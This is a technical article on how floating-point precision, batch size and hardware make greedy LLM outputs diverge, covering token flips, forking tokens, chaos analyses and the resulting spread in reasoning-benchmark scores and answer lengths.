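| Benchmark | Reasoning, BF16 | Reasoning, FP16 | Reasoning, FP32 | Non-reasoning, BF16 | Non-reasoning, FP16 | Non-reasoning, FP32 |
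|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 100% | 100% | 6.7% | 53.3% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| MATH500 | 100% | 87.8% | 6.0% | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 100% | 97.3% | 13.2% | 96.2% | 41.8% | 3.9% |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 100% | 100% | 23.3% | 98.1% | 48.1% | 3.4% |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 100% | 100% | 30.1% | 100% | 58.5% | 7.3% |

Even in FP32, the reasoning model's output varied on almost a third of the hardest programming problems. Its answers could be 16 times as long as the non-reasoning model's, which gives near-ties many more chances to occur. But length cannot fully explain the variation, because the non-reasoning model varied more often in FP32 on both sets of mathematics problems.

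A large cut in rounding error can have only a modest effect on how often long answers differ. FP16's rounding steps are eight times smaller than BF16's. For the Qwen-based reasoning model on MATH500, switching from BF16 to FP16 cut the variation in the top token's probability to about a seventh, but the share of problems with differing outputs fell only from 99.6% to 86.0%. The first difference appeared on average at token 65 in BF16, token 395 in FP16 and token 1,826 in FP32.

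Du and colleagues also found that FP16 output was much closer to FP32 output than BF16 output was. TinyLlama's greedy output matched its FP32 output on 90% of GSM8K problems in FP16 and 42% in BF16. FP16 is therefore an easy improvement for operators who can choose between the two 16-bit formats, if the model runs properly in it.

According to Yuan and colleagues, full FP32 doubles both memory use and inference time compared with BF16. Du and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown of 38% for TinyLlama on an Nvidia A10G processing one request at a time, but memory use still roughly doubled.

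Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast to reduce the memory needed for FP32 inference. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each matrix multiplication. The calculation then has FP32's small rounding errors, but the server never holds a full FP32 copy of the model. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. If full FP32 needs twice as much memory as BF16, LayerCast needs about 1.3 times as much as BF16. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged. LayerCast still requires the extra compute of FP32 arithmetic.

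LayerCast stores weights in BF16, which is less precise than FP32, but this causes no disagreement between servers as long as they all store the same weights. Du and colleagues stored one copy of TinyLlama in BF16 and another in FP16, then did all the arithmetic for both in FP32. The outputs matched on only 88% of GSM8K problems, because the two copies had slightly different weights and FP32 arithmetic can't restore the digits lost in storage.

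### Recomputing only the close calls

Because flips cluster at small margins, Du and colleagues tried using FP32 only at those steps. Their method computes the logits in 16 bits and checks the margin between the top two. If the margin is below 0.001, it repeats the final projection in FP32 and chooses the token from the new logits. This happened at roughly 1% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time.

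The threshold of 0.001 probably detects only exact ties. Two different BF16 numbers above 1.0 are at least 0.0078 apart, so two logits of ordinary size are either equal or further apart than the threshold. This would explain why 30 of TinyLlama's 59 diverging prompts fell below the threshold, the same number that had exact ties. It would also explain why thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.01 gave similar results.

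On GSM8K, the method raised the share of identical BF16 and FP16 outputs from 41% to 63% for TinyLlama and from 31% to 67% for Llama-3.2-3B. For TinyLlama, it corrected 22 of the 30 tied prompts but did not change the other 29 diverging prompts, because their margins were above the threshold. The paper's headline gain of 22 to 36 percentage points comes from these two models. Three others gained 3, 8 and 10 points, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did not improve.

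The gain also depends on hardware. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 3 points on an A10G, 14 on an A100 and 20 on an L4. For TinyLlama, it was 22, 12 and 21 points on the same GPUs, in that order. Du and colleagues did not establish why.

Recomputing only the top two logits worked as well as recomputing the logits for the whole vocabulary, so the choice was nearly always between the two highest-scoring tokens. Rounding all the logits to the nearest 0.001 without recomputing them made no difference, because the two formats had already produced different numbers and the extra rounding left each format's logits in the same order.

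In a separate TinyLlama test, the gain shrank as batch size grew, from 17 points for a single request to 7 for batches of two or four and zero for a batch of eight. Du and colleagues suggest that changing the order of addition creates a new trajectory that the repair cannot reconcile with the others. Moving from a batch of one to a batch of eight changed the hidden states by about as much as switching formats did, so a larger error does not explain the failure. Busy servers use large batches, so the method alone offers them little.

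The method also fails when precision is lower throughout the model. With every linear layer of TinyLlama in FP8, 90% of outputs differed from the BF16 ones, and the method improved agreement by only 1 point.

### Why more FP32 can produce less agreement

Extending the FP32 calculation to more of the model can make agreement between the two runs worse. The following results are for TinyLlama on the same 100 GSM8K problems, with one run starting from BF16 and the other from FP16, except in the last row.

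| What both runs compute in FP32 | Identical outputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| The final projection, only when the margin is below 0.001 | 63% |
| The final projection, at every step | 60% |
| The final normalisation and the final projection | 44% |
| Everything, with weights stored in BF16 for one run and FP16 for the other | 88% |
| Everything, with the same FP32 weights | 100% |

Two runs can agree without being accurate, and accurate arithmetic does not make them agree if they start from different numbers. One run computes 22 layers in BF16 and the other computes them in FP16, so their hidden states differ slightly before the final projection. Computing that projection in FP32 therefore does not give both runs the same logits.

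Recomputing is likely to help at an exact tie, because the 16-bit logits contain no information about which token should be chosen. At most other steps, the two runs already agree. Recomputing there replaces a shared choice with two new choices based on slightly different inputs, and a single new disagreement is enough to make the texts diverge. Du and colleagues describe the result as a third trajectory, which differs from both original 16-bit runs and from the text that a full FP32 run would have produced.

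Including the final normalisation still leaves the differences from the earlier layers and the KV cache. Those differences mostly disappear only when the whole model runs in FP32. This explanation fits the results, although Du and colleagues did not trace the new disagreements individually. The difference between 63% and 60% could easily be chance in a sample of 100, but the drop to 44% is less likely to be.

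Du and colleagues also checked how often the recomputed token matched the one FP32 would choose. Picking between the two candidates at random would match half the time. The method matched 63% of the time for TinyLlama and 51% for Qwen2.5-3B, so for Qwen2.5-3B it made the two formats agree more often without reliably finding the FP32 token.

### Why higher precision cannot guarantee the same text

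Both runs in the last row of the table used the same weights, format, GPU and batch size, so they performed the same calculation twice. The 100% there does not mean that FP32 prevents flips, since BF16 also matched itself under those conditions. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware and batch size, which makes their results a better guide, and some of their FP32 outputs differed.

Higher precision makes token changes less likely but does not prevent them. A change in batch size can still alter the last digits of an FP32 logit. With greedy decoding, this can change the token when the gap between the top two logits is smaller than the rounding error. The gap has no minimum size, and a long answer contains thousands of such gaps. More fraction bits reduce the rounding error, which makes it less likely that any gap is smaller than the error. With sampling, they narrow the ranges in which a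 random draw would select a different token, but do not eliminate those ranges.

Guaranteeing the same tokens requires the rounding errors to be identical in both runs, however large they are. Batch-invariant inference aims to achieve this by having the kernels always add the same numbers in the same order. If they do, even BF16 logits match bit for bit and every tie goes to the same token.

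## What happens to the rest of the reasoning after one token changes?

Up to the divergence point, two runs have the same text and their logits differ only by rounding. After that point, the model is continuing two different texts, so the logits can differ by any amount, and perfect arithmetic from then on would not make the runs match again. They may later write the same sentence, but the changed token is still in the text and in the KV cache, so the runs can diverge again at any step.

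Differences in answer length are one sign of this cascade. When Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, 24 of TinyLlama's 59 diverging pairs of answers differed in length. The mean difference was 34 tokens and the largest was 236. The 256-token limit on answers probably hid some differences, because two answers that both reach it have the same length.

### From a changed word to a changed answer

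A changed token may affect only the wording. It may also lead the model to reach the same answer by a different method, or to reach a different answer. The table shows how this could look for the question "What is 15% of 80?"

| What changes | One run | The other run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | So 0.15 × 80 = 12 | Thus 0.15 × 80 = 12 |
| The route | 0.15 × 80 = 12 | 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, which makes 12 |
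| The answer | 0.15 × 80 = 12 | 0.15 × 80 = 1.2 |

All three rows count as divergences if whole texts are compared, but only the last does if final answers are compared. The two measures can give very different results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in BF16 and FP16 on only 26.2% of problems, but the two programs both passed or both failed on 97.6%. The model solves about half the problems, so some of that agreement comes from cases where both programs failed.

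Du and colleagues also found that digits were over-represented by a factor of eight among the flipped tokens. A changed digit is more likely to matter than a changed "so", but it is not necessarily a mistake, because a model can do the same two calculations in either order.

### Forking tokens

Some tokens seem to affect the rest of the text far more than others. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that replacing certain tokens with others the model was also likely to choose greatly changes what follows. They call this the forking tokens hypothesis.

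To test it, they had GPT-3.5 write one answer to a question. At each position in the answer, they swapped in every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens. The model then wrote 30 new completions from that point, and a second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extracted the final answer from each. From these, they estimated how likely each final answer was at every position, then used a statistical model to look for positions where those likelihoods shifted abruptly. The procedure used about a million tokens per question, so they tested only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

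In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until token 34. The model wrote "Mia" there, and almost every completion after that ended with Mia Sara. With "Robin" in that position, the completions mostly gave other answers. Much less obvious tokens could also change the outcome. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by" at one point.

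| Task | Questions with at least one abrupt shift | Average chance of avoiding every fork |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 20% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 26% |
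| StoryCloze (writing a story with one of two endings) | 7% | 27% |

The last column comes from a survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. At each step t, the hazard h_t is the total probability of all the tokens that would greatly change the likely answers. With two possible answers, "greatly" means moving at least 42 percentage points from one to the other. The chance of getting through T steps without choosing such a token is

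S = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_T)

The paper prints a slightly different formula, but this standard version fits the paper's description and its falling curves. CoinFlip shows why the two columns can disagree. The base path moved steadily toward one answer without an abrupt shift, but at many steps the model could have picked a token that led to the other answer.

These survival figures may be too low. Completions sampled from a model already appear in proportion to their probability, and Bigelow and colleagues weight them by that probability again. A few very likely completions can then dominate the 30 samples, which makes the estimates noisier and could create false forks. GPT-3.5 is also not a reasoning model, and a model that checks its earlier work might recover from a wrong turn like "Mia".

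The top two tokens at a fork can be too far apart for rounding to change which one is chosen. In one physics question, the answer became certain when the model began writing the acceleration as 9.8. At that step, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, a logit gap of about 0.62, or five BF16 steps for logits between 16 and 32. Rounding would rarely close a gap that wide under greedy decoding. A rounding difference usually changes a greedy answer only when two tokens are nearly tied at a step that affects the outcome.

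### Where the answer is still open

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, examines a single chain of reasoning from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open reasoning model. The chain solves a problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. At each of 128 line breaks, the researchers had the model finish the solution 16 times and counted the correct final answers. The estimated chance of success changed by at least 25 percentage points at eight places. In another part of the chain, all 16 continuations from every line break were correct.

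Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance were 50% at two neighbouring line breaks, the estimates would still often differ by 25 points, so some of the eight swings could be noise. The settled region is more convincing because the result held at consecutive line breaks.

The model was still uncertain about individual tokens in the settled region. Of the ten places with the highest token uncertainty, six were in that region, where the choice of token affected only the wording. A model can also write a wrong step with great confidence. It worked better to interrupt the model after each line, prompt it for its final answer, and look for the lines where that provisional answer changed most. A signal of this type tracked the chance of success better than token uncertainty did in all eight combinations of model and benchmark tested.

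Token uncertainty can still point to places where the answer is not yet determined. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write up to 2,048 tokens with greedy decoding, then returned to the position where the model was least confident and sampled 32 continuations from there. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, greedy decoding got 50.0% right, while a majority vote among the continuations got 81.8%. Part of the gain comes from sampling and voting, since a single ordinary sampled answer was right 68.7% of the time. But the greedy answer and the 32 continuations shared the same text up to that position, so on many problems that text had not yet determined the answer.

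Whether a changed token affects the final answer depends partly on where it occurs. A change where the reasoning is already settled may alter hundreds of later words without changing the answer, but one just before a turning point could change it.

### Does a longer chain diverge more often?

If each step has the same independent chance p of a token flip, the chance that two runs have diverged by step T is

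1 − (1 − p)^T

With p at 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier illustration, this is 2.5% at 250 tokens and 63% at 10,000.

Du and colleagues expected longer chains to diverge more and tested this on 50 problems from MATH-500. They raised the token limit from 256 to 1,024 and again compared BF16 with FP16. The last column of the table shows the result expected if p were constant, based on each model's result on GSM8K, where answers averaged about 170 tokens.

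| Model | Identical on GSM8K | Average length on MATH-500 | Identical on MATH-500 | Predicted by a constant p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 41% | 606 tokens | 44% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 438 tokens | 30% | 5% |

The rate of divergence hardly changed, even though the answers were about three times as long. With only fifty problems, the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 31% for TinyLlama and 19% for Llama-3.2-3B. Even these lower bounds are far above the predictions, so a constant p is clearly wrong for these models.

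Du and colleagues suggest that the chance of divergence had reached a plateau. With a constant p, a plateau would only appear near 100%, whereas these models levelled off at 56% to 70%. The risk per step must therefore have become very small for the pairs that still matched. TinyLlama's GSM8K results show signs of this:

| Stretch of the answer | Pairs still identical at its start | Pairs that diverged in it | Share |
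|---|---|---|---|
| Up to token 50 | 100 | 33 | 33% |
| Tokens 51 to 100 | 67 | 15 | 22% |
| After token 100 | 52 | 11 | 21% |

The last stretch could be up to 156 tokens long, so the risk of divergence per token seems to have fallen throughout. Part of the fall is because some answers had already ended by then. Differences between prompts probably also contributed, since prompts with many near-ties between candidate tokens diverge early, leaving those where one token is nearly always clearly the most likely.

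Near-ties may also be unevenly spread within an answer, perhaps with many while the model is choosing a method and few while it carries out the arithmetic. But the number of near-ties cannot fully explain how often answers diverge, because Llama-3.2-3B had more of them per problem on MATH-500 than on GSM8K and diverged no more often.

The models' weakness is a bigger reason for caution. In a related test with a similarly plain prompt, TinyLlama solved only 2.3% of GSM8K's school-level problems, so its 600-token answers to competition problems can hardly count as successful reasoning. Weak models also sometimes repeat themselves, which makes each next token easy to predict and would also keep divergence low. The researchers did not check for repetition.

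Even these longer chains are short by current standards. Yuan and colleagues allowed far longer answers in their BF16 tests, and one reasoning model's outputs differed on every problem, so 70% is not a general ceiling. However, they compared 12 configurations instead of two, which gave more chances for a difference.

The MATH-500 check is good evidence against using a single p to extrapolate from short answers, but it is weak evidence that long reasoning is no more fragile than short reasoning. In the more general formula, 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_T), each p_t can be close to zero but not negative, so adding steps cannot lower the chance of divergence for a given prompt and pair of systems.

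### Is reasoning chaotic?

Physicists call a system chaotic if it follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, yet tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The gap d between two nearby trajectories then follows

d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

until it is about as large as the system allows. The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. At λ = 0.1 per token, for example, the gap would double about every seven tokens. A negative λ means that the gap shrinks.

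Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They added tiny random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, generated answers with greedy decoding, and measured the distance between the hidden states of pairs of runs at each token. At first, both runs in a pair usually chose the same tokens, and the distance stayed small and sometimes shrank, which gives a negative exponent. When the runs later chose different tokens, the distance jumped. About 10% of the pairs did not follow this pattern.

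Within a single step, the attention and feed-forward blocks, which do most of the computation in each layer, can magnify a disturbance, while the normalisation between them limits it. A disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones.

Jaca and colleagues conclude that language models show the hallmarks of chaos, but they also report that exponential curves generally fit the gap's growth poorly because most of it happens in jumps. They therefore propose a second measure, the number of tokens before two runs first differ. This is the same as the divergence point, and it describes the data better than a growth rate does.

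Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, study one forward pass at a time and generate no chains of reasoning. They changed the input to Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by a small amount and divided the resulting change in the last hidden state by the size of the input change. They found three regimes:

- In the stable regime, the input change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output is the same in every bit.
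- In the chaotic regime, the change survives, but rounding errors dominate the response. With an input change of 10⁻¹⁰ in FP32, the response was about equally strong in every direction they tried.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors. At 0.1, the response again depended on the direction, as the model's mathematics predicts.

The same regimes appeared in BF16 and in a 64-bit format, at larger and smaller input changes respectively.

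The sensitivities in the chaotic regime are very large, averaging 8.8 million for Llama on one set of questions, because they are calculated by dividing by a tiny change in the input. If the input moves by 10⁻¹⁰ and the output moves by only 0.0001, the ratio is a million. The median was zero, so at least half of the tiny steps had no effect. In the same test, the gap between the top two logits averaged 0.54, and the lowest reported value was 0.50, which left the leading token well ahead.

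The choice of token became erratic near a tie. Islam and colleagues adjusted the input for "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost level, then tried a fine grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸ in each direction. Neighbouring points on the grid gave different tokens about 16% of the time, and the areas that produced each token were split into roughly 800 patches. This supports the margin-based account of token flips, although the researchers had to create the tie themselves.

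Much of the erratic behaviour comes from the arithmetic rather than from the function the model has learned. In one direction, a single measurement gave a sensitivity above 900, while the average of 100 slightly different measurements was about 600, close to the 615 that the model's mathematics implies. The stable regime also protects less than it seems to, because rounding differences between real servers arise inside every layer, not only at the input.

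A difference in the last bit can lead to a different page of text, so "chaotic" is a fair informal description, but it fits less well as a technical term. A difference in the logits affects the text at a given step only if it changes the chosen token. The KV cache does carry small differences forward even while the two runs choose identical tokens. But the large separation comes from a discrete jump, whereas the Lyapunov exponent used to measure chaos describes smooth growth. The exponent is also a long-run average, and an answer ends after a limited number of tokens.

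Reasoning can be chaotic even if two runs reach the same answer, because many different texts can end in, say, 12. Similarly, two weather simulations can follow quite different paths and both predict rain on Friday, because it rains under many states of the atmosphere. Even a well-measured Lyapunov exponent would show how fast the texts separate, but not how often the answer changes.

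## How much do final answers, answer lengths and benchmark scores change?

The most detailed measurements of changed answers come from a June 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues. They ran four models on five benchmarks with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The configurations differ only in details that benchmark reports often leave out.

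The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (DeepSeek-Qwen below) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (DeepSeek-Llama), could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a limit of 2,048 tokens. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. Each cell gives the values for BF16, FP16 and FP32, in that order.

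| Benchmark (problems) | DeepSeek-Qwen | DeepSeek-Llama | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (30) | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 |
| MATH500 (500) | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy (182) | 1.67 / 1.28 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.92 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
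| LiveCodeBench-Medium (206) | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard (123) | 1.19 / 1.98 / 0.42 | 2.15 / 1.90 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 0.65 / 0 / 0 |

In BF16, both reasoning models varied more than both non-reasoning models on every benchmark. The largest standard deviation, 9.15 points, is the "9% variation" in the paper's abstract, a figure that Cooper and colleagues still cited in September 2026. The gap between the best and worst scores was larger. On the A100s alone, DeepSeek-Qwen solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, or 36.7% to 53.3%. The L40S scores varied even more. Three runs on four L40S GPUs had a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so the best and worst of them must have been seven or eight problems apart.

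### Nine points on a test of 30 questions

A spread of nine points sounds like a serious fault, but AIME'24 is a very short test. Suppose a model writes a fresh answer to each of N problems and solves problem i with probability p_i. The standard deviation of its score is then

SD = √( Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ) / N

Each term in the sum is at most 1/4, which it reaches when the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem. The standard deviation therefore can't exceed 0.5/√N, or 9.1 points for 30 problems. DeepSeek-Qwen's greedy scores in BF16 varied about as much as they would if the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem.

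A model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never, so its scores should vary less than if every problem were a coin toss. The same model's sampled runs, described below, suggest that drawing one new answer per problem would give a standard deviation of around 5 points. The greedy runs on the A100s were close to that, at 5.4 points, and including the L40S runs raised the overall standard deviation to 9.15. Twelve scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.5 to 15.5 points. Chance has probably inflated the 9.15 figure, because it is the largest of 20 BF16 results.

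Greedy decoding in BF16 thus behaves much like drawing one random sample per problem, even though it is meant to involve no randomness. Results on the longer benchmarks are also consistent with this. The limit in the next table is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is DeepSeek-Qwen's average BF16 score on the A100s and N is the number of problems. This is the largest standard deviation that sampling one independent answer per problem could produce, for any mix of easy and hard problems with that average score.

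| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score on A100s | Limit for one fresh answer per problem | Measured over 12 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 36.7% to 53.3% | 9.1 points | 9.15 points |
| MATH500 | 85.4% to 88.6% | 1.5 points | 1.04 points |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 69.8% to 74.2% | 3.3 points | 1.67 points |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 27.2% to 32.0% | 3.2 points | 2.28 points |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 5.7% to 7.3% | 2.2 points | 1.19 points |

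MATH500 scores look steady mainly because they average over 500 problems. Nearly all of the generated texts still differed somewhere among the 12 configurations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that precision has a larger effect on harder problems, but each benchmark's size and average score explain much of the pattern. DeepSeek-Qwen's scores varied less on the hardest programming set than on the easiest.

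The non-reasoning models seem more stable, even after allowing for their scores. On MATH500, their BF16 spreads were a little over 40% of the limit, compared with about 70% for DeepSeek-Qwen and nearly 100% for DeepSeek-Llama. Their answers are much shorter, so fewer of them end in a different result.

FP16 rounds more finely than BF16, but it gave the reasoning models a larger spread in three of the ten comparisons. This makes sense if an answer that diverges is effectively a new random sample. On AIME'24, DeepSeek-Qwen's texts first differed at token 46 on average in BF16 and at token 430 in FP16. The answers run to many thousands of tokens, so nearly all of the reasoning came after that point in both formats. Finer rounding substantially reduces the spread only when it stops most answers from diverging, as FP32 does.

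In FP32, DeepSeek-Qwen scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in every A100 configuration. That score is repeatable, but it comes from one answer per problem. The same model averaged about 54% when it sampled many answers per problem.

### Answer lengths

Yuan and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation of each problem's answer length across the 12 configurations, then averaged these values over the benchmark. The averages below are in tokens, for BF16, FP16 and FP32.

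| Benchmark | DeepSeek-Qwen | DeepSeek-Llama | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |
| MATH500 | 2,774 / 2,090 / 139 | 4,015 / 2,518 / 146 | 53 / 15 / 0 | 124 / 41 / 3 |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 5,508 / 4,283 / 263 | 4,733 / 3,652 / 106 | 8 / 1 / 0 | 31 / 5 / 0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 8,893 / 8,027 / 548 | 8,241 / 7,842 / 646 | 26 / 6 / 0 | 60 / 7 / 1 |
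| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 8,036 / 7,477 / 646 | 7,518 / 6,827 / 691 | 36 / 9 / 0 | 78 / 16 / 3 |

A few very long answers can produce a spread of 9,000 tokens even if the rest are similar in length. If ten of the 12 answers to a problem stopped at 10,000 tokens and the other two ran to the limit of 32,768, the standard deviation would be about 8,900.

Some answers very likely ran to the limit. In FP32, DeepSeek-Llama's answers to two AIME problems differed in text but had identical lengths in all 12 configurations, which would be a strange coincidence unless the limit had cut them off. Greedy decoding also makes endless repetition more likely. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) found that models reading long documents fell into such loops up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.0.

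Yuan and colleagues warn that this variation undermines research on shortening chains of reasoning, where length is the main result. Averaging over a whole benchmark reduces the variation. If lengths vary independently from problem to problem, a spread of 9,190 tokens per AIME problem implies a spread of at least 1,700 in the average over all 30. A change of GPU could therefore easily account for a 1,000-token reduction on AIME'24 measured from one greedy run before applying a method and one after. On MATH500, the average would vary by only about 120 tokens.

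### When each score averages many samples

Many researchers avoid greedy decoding and report the average of several sampled runs. Yuan and colleagues tested this too, at temperature 0.7, on two or four A100 GPUs with the same three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the average AIME'24 score across those six configurations for BF16, FP16 and FP32.

| Model | 16 runs per problem | 64 runs per problem |
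|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 1.72 / 0.83 / 1.18 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 1.51 / 1.88 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 / 0.23 / 0.78 | 0.42 / 0.29 / 0.13 |
| Limit from sampling alone | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Averaging k runs per problem divides the coin-toss limit by √k, which gives the last row. Every measured spread is below the corresponding limit. The paper nevertheless attributes the spreads largely to limited precision, which it describes as a source of variance beyond the intended randomness. It concludes that researchers who use BF16 may need substantially more runs to reach the same confidence.

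That conclusion doesn't follow. If every configuration uses the same random numbers, perfect arithmetic would give all six the same score. Rounding makes the answers diverge, so each configuration ends up with a different set of samples, and the scores differ only by as much as they would if the researcher had changed the seed. Someone who already uses a new seed for every run should see the same spread in BF16 as in FP32, unless rounding also changes how often the model succeeds.

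In FP32, Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly 11.46% in all six configurations with 16 runs and exactly 11.25% in all six with 64, so the configurations probably shared their random numbers. Higher precision makes scores more repeatable, but the 11.25% is no closer to the model's true average than a BF16 score from the same number of runs.

Oddly, DeepSeek-Qwen's results with 64 runs had the largest spread in FP32 and the smallest in BF16. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems and sampling chance. They are probably right, because with six scores per format, a gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the true spreads were equal. But chance could also explain most of the differences between formats for the reasoning models, including those that seem to favour FP32.

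The FP32 spread was not close to zero, even though the model's greedy answers to the same problems never diverged in FP32, so differences other than rounding may have contributed. With 16 runs in FP32, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.00%, 5.42% and 3.75% at the three batch sizes, and it got the same three scores with two GPUs as with four. Changing the number of GPUs also changes the rounding, yet the scores stayed the same, so the batch size may have affected which random numbers each answer received. The paper does not examine this possibility.

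### A new draw or a worse model

If rounding changes which answers the model samples but not its expected score, the average scores of two configurations converge as a researcher adds runs. But if rounding makes the model better or worse, a gap remains even with many runs. The next table averages the published sampled scores over the six configurations to look for such a bias.

| Model and benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
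|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen, AIME'24, 64 runs | 54.9% | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-Llama, AIME'24, 64 runs | 42.7% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, MATH500, 4 runs | 90.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-Llama, MATH500, 4 runs | 84.8% | 84.1% | 83.8% |

DeepSeek-Qwen scored almost the same in BF16 and FP32. In BF16, DeepSeek-Llama scored about a point lower on AIME'24 but about a point higher on MATH500, which doesn't suggest a general loss of ability. GPU type also had no clear effect. The published standard deviations imply that DeepSeek-Qwen's average greedy scores on AIME'24 differed by about 5 points between the two GPU types. With six runs on each, a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

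Choosing greedy decoding (temperature 0) mattered more. On the A100s, DeepSeek-Qwen's greedy BF16 scores on AIME'24 averaged 45.6%, about nine points below its average with sampling, and they were still not repeatable.

### The same total from different questions

A benchmark score can stay almost the same even when many answers change. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 GSM8K problems, it got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16. It solved 18 problems in both formats, nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16.

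For two independent answers, the chance that exactly one is correct is 2p(1 − p). The share D of questions that change between two runs therefore gives an estimate of how much the score should vary:

SD = √( D / 2N )

With D at 19% and 100 questions, this is 3.1 points. The total changed by only one point because the gains and losses happened to nearly cancel.

Only 2% of Llama-3.2-3B's GSM8K results changed between formats. It had its normal chat template and solved 66% of the problems, whereas Qwen2.5-3B worked from a bare prompt. Rounding is unlikely to change the result on a problem that a model usually solves or usually fails, so the 19% may reflect the set-up as much as the arithmetic. Most answers were also limited to 256 tokens, which could have cut off longer solutions and made them wrong.

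On programming problems, outcomes matched far more often than texts did, as in Qwen2.5-3B's HumanEval results above. TinyLlama's two programs for each HumanEval problem had the same outcome on all 164 problems, although only 32% of the texts matched. But TinyLlama may fail most of these problems whatever it writes, so Qwen2.5-3B's results are better evidence that differently worded programs often do the same thing.

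On GSM8K, TinyLlama gave the same text in both formats on 41% of problems and the same final number on 58%, so the final answer still changed on 42%.

### Larger models and long agent tasks

Yuan and colleagues' main figures come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that were current in early 2025, and they did not test large models. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the 12-configuration study on larger reasoning models. Newer work on agents, which call tools and act over many steps, gives some idea of what happens with larger models and longer runs, but it does not separate the effects of rounding from those of other causes.

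In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models of 32 to 123 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for an agent to fix, and ran each setup ten times. At temperature 0, the standard deviation of the score was between 1.0 and 1.8 points. Qwen3-32B's scores in one of the two agent programs ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. This is close to the limit of 1.9 points for one independent attempt per task, so this larger model's greedy runs also behaved much like random samples.

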